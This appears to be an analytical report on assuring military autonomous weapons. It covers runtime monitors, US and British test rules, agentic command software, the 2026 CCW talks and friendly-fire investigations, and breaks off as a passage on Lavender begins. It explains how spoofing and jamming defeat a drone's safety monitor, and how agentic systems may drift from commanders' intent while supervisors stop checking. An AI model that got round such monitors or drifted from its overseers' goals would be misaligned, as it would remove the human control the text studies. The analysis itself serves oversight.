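Nobody has a comparable formula for "this is a lawful target". The answer can depend on whether the soldiers beside the gun are surrendering, who is in the house behind it and how much military advantage the commander expects. A programmer could substitute the rule "the score for 'gun' is at least 0.9", and a monitor would enforce it perfectly. But the proof would only cover whether the monitor compares the score with 0.9 correctly, not whether the object is a gun, so the monitor would also approve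 the haystack that scored 0.94.

BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026) describes a "deterministic layer" that checks every proposed action against geofences, human authorisation and rules of engagement. The manufacturer presents no test results to support this claim. Software can check exactly whether a valid authorisation code is present, but it can do the same for a rule that requires judgement about harm to civilians only if someone first defines that judgement in terms of sensor readings, and the definition may be wrong.

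Engineers can reply that a proof can be used to confine the weapon to a place, a time and a type of object without settling whether an attack is lawful. Commanders remain responsible for choosing limits within which attacks would be lawful. If there are two civilian vehicles per square kilometre and the detector wrongly accepts 5 per cent of them, a search of 100 square kilometres would produce about ten wrong targets on average, while a search of one square kilometre would produce 0.1.

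This reply is good where commanders can keep civilians out of the area, but much weaker in a town. The limit on target type is less secure than the limits on place and time because it normally relies on the recognition model, and the proof shows only that the model produced an approved label. Sometimes a simple measurement can help. For example, an anti-ship weapon could reject anything shorter than 100 metres, which would protect fishing boats but not large ferries.

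Limits on place and time still work only if the sensed state is correct. If spoofing makes the strike drone in the geofence example appear 300 metres further from the fence than it is, the backup will take over 300 metres too late. The drone will cross the boundary by 250 metres, even though the monitor worked as designed. Checks on the sensor data make this less likely, but the proof does not cover errors that the checks miss.

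Hobbs and colleagues discuss models that allow for uncertainty, where the monitor accepts an action only if every position within the possible error would be safe. This makes the usable area smaller. Suppose the strike drone operates in a square zone two kilometres wide and loses satellite navigation. At first it must turn back 355 metres from the edge. After five minutes on the poor motion sensors described earlier, its position may be wrong by 450 metres, so it must turn back at 805 metres, and only a central patch 390 metres wide remains. After about six minutes, no part of the zone is safe enough, and the monitor has to end the mission unless a camera or another sensor can correct the position. An enemy who can keep jamming that long can therefore stop the attack without deceiving the drone.

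## Official test rules and trial results

Engineers can calculate how long a drone may fly under jamming before its monitor has to end the mission, but officials decide whether an army should buy a drone that an enemy can stop with six minutes of jamming or a less cautious one that may stray over its boundary. They base that decision on test results and written rules. The American rules are public and detailed but contain almost no numbers.

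### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests of semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Testers must include enemy countermeasures and repeated cyber attacks, and look for unplanned behaviour. If a weapon uses AI, they must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram its algorithms with new data.

The directive also requires the control station to show a trained operator the system's status, which actions the operator must take, which the system will take by itself, and how to switch functions on and off. A screen that showed only the word "tracking" during the imagined drone's final approach would probably not meet this requirement, because the crew could not tell whether the drone would continue if the video failed. The armed services must certify that operators are suitably trained, and commanders may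 use a weapon only in ways consistent with its design, testing and approval.

Apart from a few exempt categories, autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering for the first and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. The first review mostly covers designs and plans, including whether the weapon will stay within its time and area limits, while evidence is required for the second.

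| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations of the controls, tactics and training show that they can |
| Reliability | The service has plans for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including possible enemy action |
| Faults found later | No separate item | Developers have shown that they can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct them |
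| Changes in use | No separate item | The service is ready to monitor changes in the environment, the data and the way crews use the weapon |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review unless they have a mode in which they are meant to act autonomously. The imagined drone locks onto a gun that a person chose, so it needs tests but no senior approval. If the army added a mode in which the drone searched the treeline by itself, the review would apply even if crews used that mode on only one flight in a hundred. Supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones against incoming equipment such as missiles are also exempt. So are autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

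The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not extend to the directive's separate testing rules, so the rules still require the service to test the weapon, but the three reviewing officials no longer have to confirm that it did.

Testing continues after a weapon enters service. Developers must show that each software change leaves the critical safety features intact, and the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, can order further tests if the change adds an operating state or alters the moves between states. Suppose a drone has five states: transit, search, track, attack and abort. There are 20 possible moves between them, many of which the designer will have forbidden, and adding a sixth state would raise the number to 30. A tester who checked only the five states would miss an update that lets the drone go from "abort" back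 to "attack" when its radio link returns, even though that update removes an important protection.

The directive's main weakness is its imprecise wording. Tests must give "sufficient confidence", and the standard must suit the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. This sensibly lets officials demand more of a weapon that searches for targets over a city than of one that guards a ship. But two groups of officials could also review the same 300 successful trials and reach opposite decisions without either breaking the rules.

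### The order to revise the directive

NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum that ordered a revision of the directive, set a 90-day deadline that passed on 3 September. No new text appears to be public, so the Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a text without releasing it. Until a new version is released, outsiders can compare test results only with the 2023 text.

The memorandum also orders yearly reviews of the rules, which would help them keep up with the technology. But a weapon that takes three years to develop could pass its first review under one version of the rules and have its second under another. The Pentagon would then have to decide whether test plans based on the earlier version are still valid.

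### The Pentagon's guidebook for testers

The directive sets out what officials should demand but gives testers little guidance on producing it. In September 2025, the Department of Defense published a guidebook to help them. The guidebook is advisory and mainly covers tests during development. It lists several unsolved problems: requirements are often vague or untestable, software that nobody can inspect behaves in unknown ways outside the tested scenarios, and measures of how well people and autonomous machines work together are not yet mature. Removing the operator's continuous control also moves responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

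The recommended method is to break the mission and the system into parts, test them repeatedly as the design develops, and gather the results into an assurance case. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, describe an assurance case as a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. For the imagined drone, the claim might be that it breaks off whenever it leaves its assigned area, and the evidence might be 200 flights in which it did so. The argument would have to show why those flights, made over a test range in Nevada, are evidence of how the drone would behave near a Russian jammer.

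Several of the guidebook's methods would help testers to build the drone's case:

1. They rewrite vague requirements. "Avoid harming civilians" becomes a set of conditions that someone can measure, such as breaking off within one second when the operator presses a button.
2. They look for dangerous commands with System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that treats accidents as failures of control. For each command, analysts ask what happens if it comes too early, too late or not at all, or if it comes when it should not. An "abort" command that arrives while the drone is above a school can be as dangerous as one that never arrives.
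3. They run simulations with many combinations of light, weather and terrain, and search for the conditions in which behaviour suddenly changes.
4. They move to cheaper substitute aircraft and then to the real one, mixing live flights with simulated enemies.
5. They let a hostile team attack the system, and record the software's internal decisions so that they can see why it failed.
6. They certify it for particular tasks. The drone might qualify to follow a road by itself but not to choose a target.

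The results of step 3 are only as reliable as the simulator, so testers have to compare the simulator's predictions with live results. Suppose it predicts that the drone will lose its target on 5 per cent of flights, but the drone loses it on 8 of 40 live flights. If the prediction were right, fewer than 1 in 1,000 series of 40 flights would have 8 or more losses. The testers should then distrust the simulator's other results, including the thousands of successful attacks they have not checked in live flights.

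The guidebook does not cover systems that help people make decisions but take no physical action themselves. It therefore excludes a program that picks targets and shows them to an officer on a screen, even though the program has much the same power as an autonomous weapon if the officer approves every target.

### British and Russian approaches

Britain's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive from November 2024, by contrast covers AI throughout defence, including software that only advises people. A program that recommends targets therefore comes under the same directive as the software in a weapon. Because the rules have to suit a logistics tool as well as a missile, they can be less specific about either. The directive also requires the main parts of the ministry to appoint a senior officer who is accountable for the responsible use of AI.

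Russia has published a position on autonomous weapons but no comparable test rules. According to a UN transcript, its delegate told a conference in September 2026 that human control is important for complying with the laws of war, but that each state should choose the forms and methods of control. He saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Outsiders cannot tell from this position what tests a Russian weapon must pass before it reaches the front.

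### What trials have shown

How often weapons pass their tests can't be learned from the written rules, and few results are public. The most detailed recent ones concern boats. In August 2025, Reuters reported that during a US Navy test off California the previous month, one drone boat stalled and another ran into its side, jumped over its deck and landed in the water. In an earlier incident, a drone boat accelerated while a crewed support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water, and he was rescued. Reuters attributed the incidents to software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. The Pentagon paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of that autonomy software. The company defended its product's safety and capability.

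The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats using Anduril's software had failed during another exercise off California that May. Sailors warned of a danger to life. Anduril replied that such problems are a normal part of developing weapons.

Anduril has a point, since a trial that never produces a failure is probably too easy. The reports also don't give total hours or missions, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. But these boats failed at basic tasks in peacetime, without enemy jamming. Sailors near an experimental boat also face a risk that the company's engineers do not. Anduril's reply would be more persuasive with figures showing that the same fault became rarer after each correction.

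The faults between the boats' systems resemble those in DOT&E's much older test of aircraft identification, where the coded signals worked but some command systems used different versions of a message standard. A supplier can test its own component thoroughly and still miss such a fault, so somebody has to test the whole assembly. A buyer has more reason than any single supplier to pay for that test.

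DOT&E is the office best placed to insist on it. Under the directive, it oversees standards for realistic tests, approves the test plans of major programmes and sets standards for the data that services collect after fielding. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, arguing that the office's work duplicated work elsewhere in the department. The services run their own tests, but they also want their programmes to succeed, which is why Congress created a separate office.

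### Human oversight in software purchases

The rules that apply to a weapon also depend on how the Pentagon buys it. The Pentagon now buys much of its software through the Software Acquisition Pathway, a procedure that favours early delivery and frequent updates. Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether the pathway's documents give programme offices guidance on software that contains AI in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*

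The study traced two fictional programmes through the planning stage. The first combines camera, radar and intelligence data to recommend targets to a person. The second plans fuel-efficient flights without machine learning, and served as a comparison so that a general fault in the procedure would not be mistaken for a problem with AI. The study rated the guidance on each of five concerns as "explicit", "partial" or "absent".

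| Concern | Rating for the targeting program | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | The AI-specific advice is in supplementary documents that an office may overlook |
| Data | Partial | No minimum standard for recording origins or checking labels |
| Security and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data and model |
| Updates | Partial | No clear trigger for retraining |
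| Human oversight | Partial | No standard review or criterion for deciding whether it is good enough |

The guidance on human oversight covers accountability, intended uses and the ability to keep control of the system. But Lugo and Davis found that the documents and reviews an office uses to run a programme did not incorporate this guidance. An office could write that "a human will remain in the loop" and move on to the next stage without stating how many of the software's mistakes that human must catch. Whether it set a more specific requirement would depend on who worked there.

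The gap in traceability would matter most after a mistaken attack. Investigators would want to know whether the cause was a software flaw, poisoned training data or an altered model. If nobody recorded which data and settings produced the version in use that day, investigators may be unable to find out, and the army could keep using the faulty version.

These ratings are one analyst's judgements about two imaginary programmes. The analyst has experience of military purchasing, but another analyst might have drawn the line between "partial" and "explicit" elsewhere. The study also stops before development begins, so it cannot show whether real offices fill the gaps themselves. They may not do so consistently. Lugo and Davis cite a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, that programmes had adopted modern software practices unevenly despite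 updated policies.

Their main list of purchasing documents omits Directive 3000.09, which has requirements for operator controls. Those requirements would help if the targeting program counted as part of a weapon. If it counted as a separate decision aid, neither the directive nor the testers' guidebook would cover it.

### Eight assumptions about testing

Newer command software widens this gap. Agentic systems pursue a goal through many steps, choosing their own tools and sources and remembering earlier results. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is meant to use such systems to scan intelligence and offer options to commanders. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing". Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices to see whether existing methods could provide such testing. They identified eight assumptions behind those methods and argue that agentic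 systems weaken all of them.

| Assumption | Why an agentic system weakens it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each class | Two actions of the same type can have very different consequences |
| Testers know the inputs beforehand | The system chooses what to look up while it works |
| Connections to other systems stay fixed | New tools, agents and allied systems can join after approval |
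| Repeated trials are independent runs of a stable process | Each step affects the next, so early differences can grow |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | The system's memory changes its behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | The system sets its own intermediate goals and may drift from the commander's intent |
| Parts behave together as they did alone | Each agent receives material that another agent has just written |
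| A person can understand the system and stop it in time | Recommendations can arrive faster than staff can check them |

One of the paper's scenarios illustrates the first assumption. A system proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another. It then proposes moving the unit that shields the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who classes both as "unit reassignments" and samples only one may approve software that would leave the main force exposed.

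The fifth is harder to detect. In another scenario, a system maintains a picture of ships at sea and passes it from one watch officer to the next, mixing its own guesses with what the sensors observed. After a month it may behave differently than it did in testing, but the version number is the same and nothing prompts a new test. Freezing the memory would restore the tested system but remove the feature the navy wanted.

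Dependence between trials can be put into numbers. If testers make *n* runs in groups of *m*, and runs in a group share a memory that gives their results a correlation of *r*, the runs carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With 300 runs in groups of 30 and a correlation of 0.2, that is 300/6.8, or about 44. If none of the 300 failed, a tester who ignored the correlation would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The evidence supports a limit closer to 7 per cent.

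The last assumption concerns the supervisor. Richard and colleagues point out that approval rates rise both when a system improves and when officers stop checking it. If a system's recommendations are right 97 per cent of the time, a perfect supervisor approves 97 per cent of them, while one who never checks approves them all. An army that tracked only the approval rate could mistake a lack of checking for success, so it needs to record what officers reject and why.

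The paper does not assess how to test supervision, which would require experiments on people. Most of its argument is reasoning from how the systems work, and nobody tested the eight assumptions on a real command system. The paper also relies on public documents, so secret programmes may have solved some of the problems. The reasoning is still strong for memory and changing connections, because a test of last month's configuration cannot cover a database that an ally connected this morning. It is weaker for the claim that testers cannot sort behaviour into classes, because they could make the classes finer, for example by separating reassignments of combat units from all others, though they would have to think of the distinction first.

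Richard and colleagues conclude that broad claims such as "this system is safe for command" lack adequate support, but narrower ones may be possible as methods mature. A tester might show that an agent is fit to plan fuel deliveries in one region, that separate software blocks any order outside that role, and that the agent's plans vary by a known amount when it repeats the same task. Each result would have an expiry date and name someone responsible for renewing it.

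Testing even these narrower claims requires judging long chains of actions, because an unsafe step can go unnoticed when the final plan is good. Developers have tried using one language model to grade another's work. In the first expert-labelled test of such graders, none did well on every type of task, and their verdicts can change when someone rewords the instructions without changing the meaning.

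### Fielding early or testing first

Supporters of early fielding argue that by the end of a year of careful trials, the enemy may have already replaced the equipment that a weapon was tested against. Test ranges also cannot reproduce the latest jammers or decoys, and Richard and colleagues accept that some evidence can be gathered only in service. Troops waiting for the weapon have to fight with something else, which may be less accurate.

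The opposing argument is that combat is a poor way to test weapons. A drone that destroys itself in an attack also destroys much of the evidence of what it hit, especially if jamming had already cut the video. Suppose a new drone makes 1,000 attacks and hits the wrong object in 1 per cent of them. If crews can establish what it hit in only a fifth of cases, they can expect to confirm about two of the ten mistakes, and there is an 11 per cent chance that they will confirm none. The army could then expand the programme because no mistakes had been recorded.

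The two sides are partly talking about different failures. A drone crash in a field costs money, but the makers learn from it, so early fielding is a reasonable way to reduce crashes. They also learn when a drone hits an ambulance, but the people inside are harmed. Fielding systems quickly is easier to defend when an army records every outcome it can, begins with tasks in which mistakes do little harm, and decides beforehand which failures will stop the programme. It is hardest to defend when urgency becomes the reason for collecting no data.

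The directive requires developers to be able to reprogram a weapon quickly and to test it again after changes. If an army can produce a new version in a day but needs a month to test it, it will be under pressure in every war to shorten or skip the tests. Faster testing would relieve that pressure, and so would limiting which parts of the software developers may change without a full retest.

### The Geneva conference

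National rules bind only the states that write them, and those states can waive or rewrite them. Many governments therefore want an international treaty. Their best opportunity in 2026 was the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which ended in Geneva on 21 November.

The convention works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, its main provisions were in brackets, which mark disagreement. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still referred to negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and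 the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

The legal news service Jurist reports that the expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument. Governments will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

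Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". Løvold calls it non-committal and thinks governments serious about binding rules will have to look elsewhere. The mandate keeps the United States and Russia in the discussion, and a treaty without them would not bind two of the states most likely to use such weapons. But both can veto a binding text in 2028, and by then armies will have had two more years to buy weapons that the text might have restricted.

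The conference's mandate contains little on human control or reliability, so details on both have to come from the expert group's earlier drafts. The group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* called for human judgement and control suited to the context. It also called on states not to acquire autonomous weapons they could not use lawfully, except in small numbers for training and developing countermeasures.

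A July 2026 draft went further on testing by requiring tests in realistic and varied conditions, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The draft also required the functions that identify, select and attack targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable". It prohibited using a weapon if its effects could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires.

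The ICRC also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to limit the targets of other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The limit is relevant to reliability because a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry families in the afternoon, so a weapon could recognise the bus correctly and still attack civilians. A tank seldom changes its role in that way, although its crew may be surrendering.

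Before adopting its report in September, the group changed the July text and deleted paragraphs that Austria considered important. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that the report did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

The group's chair summarised the adopted elements in remarks that the United Nations transcribed automatically. The elements require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, and they list measures to reduce risk at different stages of a weapon's life. Those measures are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. This is a weaker standard than reliability, because a commander may understand that a drone attacks the wrong vehicle one time in ten.

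## Investigations of mistaken attacks under human supervision

Air-defence crews have supervised automated weapons for decades. On a warship or in a missile battery, software follows each moving object as a "track" and suggests what it may be, and a person decides whether to fire, often within a minute. After some mistaken attacks, investigators could compare the crew's memories with radar recordings and logbooks. None of these weapons was a drone, but the supervisors had much the same task as the commander of the imagined drone, who has very little time to judge whether a label on a screen is correct.

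### USS Gettysburg, 2024

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 fighters returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The missiles destroyed one fighter, whose two crew members ejected safely, and narrowly missed the other. The Navy published a heavily redacted report on 4 December 2025.

The cruiser was in charge of defending the carrier group against aircraft and missiles. According to *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an analysis by an Indian Air Force officer, it had known faults in its IFF equipment and in Link 16, the data link by which ships and aircraft share their positions. In the week before the incident, the ship's logbook recorded an average of 11 IFF faults a day. The IFF failed five more times in the last five hours before the incident, and nobody reported this to the carrier group, whose standing orders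 required working IFF on every American ship.

The crew also had little practice with the rest of the group. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, and the Navy had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days because it lacked a refuelling ship. The crew had a couple of printed slides from the briefing for that night's operation, but they left out the plan for the defensive fighters.

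The carrier launched its strike on Houthi forces in Yemen early that evening. (Times are in UTC, three hours behind the Red Sea.) The cruiser's Link 16 failed at about 18:15 and stayed down until just after 21:00. The Houthis fired back sooner than the crew expected, so commanders sent some of the strike jets to intercept drones and missiles. According to Air Force Times, the cruiser's captain told investigators that this decision surprised him, and he called his superiors to object.

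As the last jets returned, a new watch took over in the cruiser's combat information centre. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know the IFF was faulty. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that a helicopter landing on the ship reduced the ship's radar coverage, and that the radar aircraft overhead had problems with its own radar. People on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

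At 23:23 the cruiser's crew detected two incoming jets, labelled the tracks "unknown" and then mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. A minute later they announced by radio that they were engaging the first track, and fired. About 40 seconds later they fired at the second. The first jet's pilot assumed the missile was meant for a drone until it turned towards him. The second jet's crew accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

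#### The evidence that the jets were friendly

Investigators found "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets, and Shukla's chronology suggests some of them. The first jet was flying at 300 knots and 2,000 feet and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. The second was five nautical miles behind it at 5,000 feet. An anti-ship missile usually flies faster and much closer to the water. Elsewhere in the group, a military lawyer noticed that a track the cruiser had called a missile was marked as friendly, and someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

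The faulty IFF probably did most harm by making a friendly jet's silence look like evidence that it was hostile. Suppose, for illustration, that a track near the carrier was as likely to be a returning jet as a missile, and that 95 per cent of friendly jets answer when the equipment works. With working equipment, silence lowers the chance that the track is friendly from 50 per cent to about 5. If the equipment is broken, no friendly jet answers, so silence leaves the chance at 50 per cent. A crew unaware of the fault would have underestimated that chance about tenfold.

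*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a post on Station HYPO, a blog by naval veterans and enthusiasts, adds that the ship's missile system automatically sends an IFF query to each target before firing and will not shoot at one that gives a valid reply. The blog is a weak source for a technical claim. If the claim is right, this check would not stop the system from firing on a friendly aircraft when the IFF is broken. A safer design would distinguish a missing reply from a broken IFF and require another form of identification when the IFF is broken.

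#### Forty seconds to object

The carrier group used "command by negation", in which subordinates act on their own judgement unless a superior overrules them. The superior's role is like that of a human on the loop, except that he supervises a person instead of a machine. The radio announcement gave the carrier's staff a chance to object, but they had about 40 seconds to recognise the mistake and get an order through in time to save the second jet. The officer on duty ordered a cease-fire almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

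The investigation found that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). That criticism may be fair, but commanders should not rely on a veto that leaves so little time. The crew would have had a better chance of preventing the attack earlier in the evening, by reporting the IFF fault or asking for a list of airborne aircraft.

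#### Who and what the Navy blamed

The Navy put most of the blame on the captain, whose decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This overreliance resembles the automation bias in the laboratory experiments. The Navy's public summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists only poor joint training, poor cohesion and the crew's failure to speak up.

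That summary leaves out the equipment faults. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, although it also reports the IFF malfunction and the radar fault. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and affected ships "across the board". The Navy has since spent more than $55 million on correcting faults in the Aegis weapon system. If many crews had the same faulty software, replacing one captain would not have fixed the misleading display.

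The captain is still partly responsible, because his own ship's logbook listed the fault. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed the investigation, wrote that he too had failed to assess the combined effect of the equipment problems and the lack of training.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning to an air base in Kuwait guarded by an American Patriot missile battery. The battery misidentified the second Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen. An American board found that the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was probably not working. British investigators also criticised the Patriot's criteria for identifying such missiles, its rules of engagement and the crew's training.

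Shukla writes that the crew could have waited, because nobody expected anti-radiation missiles in that area. A few more seconds of radar data might have led the software to change its classification. The crew also lacked the communications equipment to receive the wider picture of the airspace, so it could not easily ask whether anyone else recognised the track.

On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot after the software classified the jet as a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre describes how a commander ordered the battery to bring its launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. A commander was in charge and the crew had a chance to stop the attack, but they lost that chance through one order whose effect depended on the battery's mode.

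The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in a report whose summary appeared in 2005. It found three broad problems:

- IFF had performed poorly.
- Patriot units had too little access to what other sensors could see.
- The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

This procedure suited the attack the designers had planned for, in which many missiles would arrive at once. In 2003, by the board's count, Patriot units faced nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. If the software misclassified only one of every 10,000 of those flights as a missile, it would give about four false warnings alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would be wrong.

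The Patriot's error rate can look very low or very high depending on the denominator. Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about 1 in 20,000, which is the figure of interest to a pilot who has to fly past a battery every day. But if the Patriots attacked nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, 18 per cent of the objects they attacked were friendly, and the crew can use that figure to judge how much to doubt the next warning.

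In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work as an engineering psychologist in Army air defence. He blames "undisciplined automation", in which designers automated tasks without enough thought about what people would still have to do, and inadequate training for those remaining tasks. An American Patriot platoon leader quoted by Shukla made a similar complaint about practice battles: "all it trains you to do is just react."

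If Hawley is right, adding an approval button to the Patriot would not have been enough, because a crew that has practised only fast reactions will press it quickly. Crews would also need exercises in which most tracks are friendly and the correct response is usually to wait, as it was in 2003. Such exercises are dull and take time away from practising for the mass missile attack that could destroy the battery.

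### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that Iran's air force also used. A naval analyst told the American Homefront Project (2025) that the people watching the display thought the airliner was an F-14 fighter descending to attack them.

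Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation and had the ship's data recordings, which showed that the aircraft had been climbing steadily and sending a civilian IFF code. The ship's radar had measured the aircraft's altitude correctly and the computer had stored the right values, but the crew told the captain that the aircraft was descending.

One operator reported a military IFF code, probably because he had left his equipment listening to the area around the airport, where a military aircraft was also transmitting, and attributed that aircraft's reply to the airliner. Later analysts found a possible source for the error about height. The computer had given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for another aircraft, so anyone who asked about the old number would have received the other aircraft's height.

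The display made this kind of mistake easy to make. The large shared screens did not show altitude, so operators had to read it from a smaller screen and compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. An arrow beside the track would have shown this directly. Software can calculate the arrow's direction from two radar measurements without judging what the aircraft is or what its pilot intends.

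The captain also had a reason not to wait, because in May 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit the American frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, after the ship failed to defend itself. Always requiring captains to hold fire until they were certain would have prevented the Vincennes shootdown but made another attack like the one on the Stark more likely.

### Which checks could have worked

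| Case | Sensors and IFF | Software | People | A check that might have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Faulty IFF and reduced radar coverage | IFF fault common to many ships | New watch did not know of the fault; crew took landing jets for missiles | A warning on the screen that IFF is not working |
| Tornado, 2003 | Aircraft's IFF probably not working | Criteria for missiles too broad | Crew fired without waiting | A short delay and access to the shared air picture |
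| F/A-18, 2003 | No specific fault established here | Jet classified as a ballistic missile | Commander readied launchers in automatic mode | A separate command to fire |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Radar measured height correctly | Confusing display and reused track number | Crew reported a climb as a descent | An arrow showing whether the aircraft is climbing |

Most of the checks in the last column are simple, and none requires a better recognition model. They would have given the supervisor a fact that a machine or another person already had. Requiring human approval would have added little, since people had already approved three of the four attacks and took the decisive step in the other. However, the table was compiled with hindsight, and adding a warning or an arrow after every accident will eventually make the screen too crowded to read in a minute.

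Classifying causes as human error or software fault also involves judgement. An investigator can blame the software on the Vincennes for the missing arrow or the crew for not comparing two numbers. *Machine Failing* treats the Vincennes and Patriot cases as failures of software development and procurement. It also describes the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and a tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. Early findings of human error therefore deserve some doubt, especially when the organisation that bought the equipment also runs the inquiry.

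### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

On the morning of 2 March 2026, during Iranian missile and drone attacks, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters. CENTCOM, the US military command for the region, reported in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that all six crew members survived. No published finding appears to explain the cause.

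The unofficial accounts conflict. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that people familiar with the incident suspect at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 of shooting down the American F-15s, and that it is unclear whether the American jets had their IFF switched on. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reports a general consensus that a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible. Janes reports that three pilots claimed on Iranian state television that their low-level raid had confused Kuwait's forces.

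In September, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that figures from the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, list the three US F-15E jets as friendly-fire losses. This confirms that the jets were lost to friendly fire, but not what caused it.

Commentators have proposed remedies even though the cause of the incident is not publicly known. Defense.info's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* (2026) argues that IBCS, an American network that shares radar tracks among air-defence units, would probably have prevented it. That is plausible if a ground battery fired because it lacked radar tracks that other units had, but less convincing if a fighter pilot fired at aircraft in front of him. A title that mentions "the Peril of AI" is premature, because no public evidence shows that an AI system chose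 the targets.

Even less is known about the newest case, in which the pilot of an American F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) quotes a preliminary assessment that he ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". It is unclear whether anything hit the jet. The pilot survived, and several outlets reported that an uncrewed boat brought him to safety. The military's full investigation continues.

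### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

The best-known account of hurried human approval comes from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, which the journalist Yuval Abraham published in April 2024 in *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew site *Local Call*. The officers described a program called Lavender, which scored residents of Gaza by how closely their data resembled that of known militants. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

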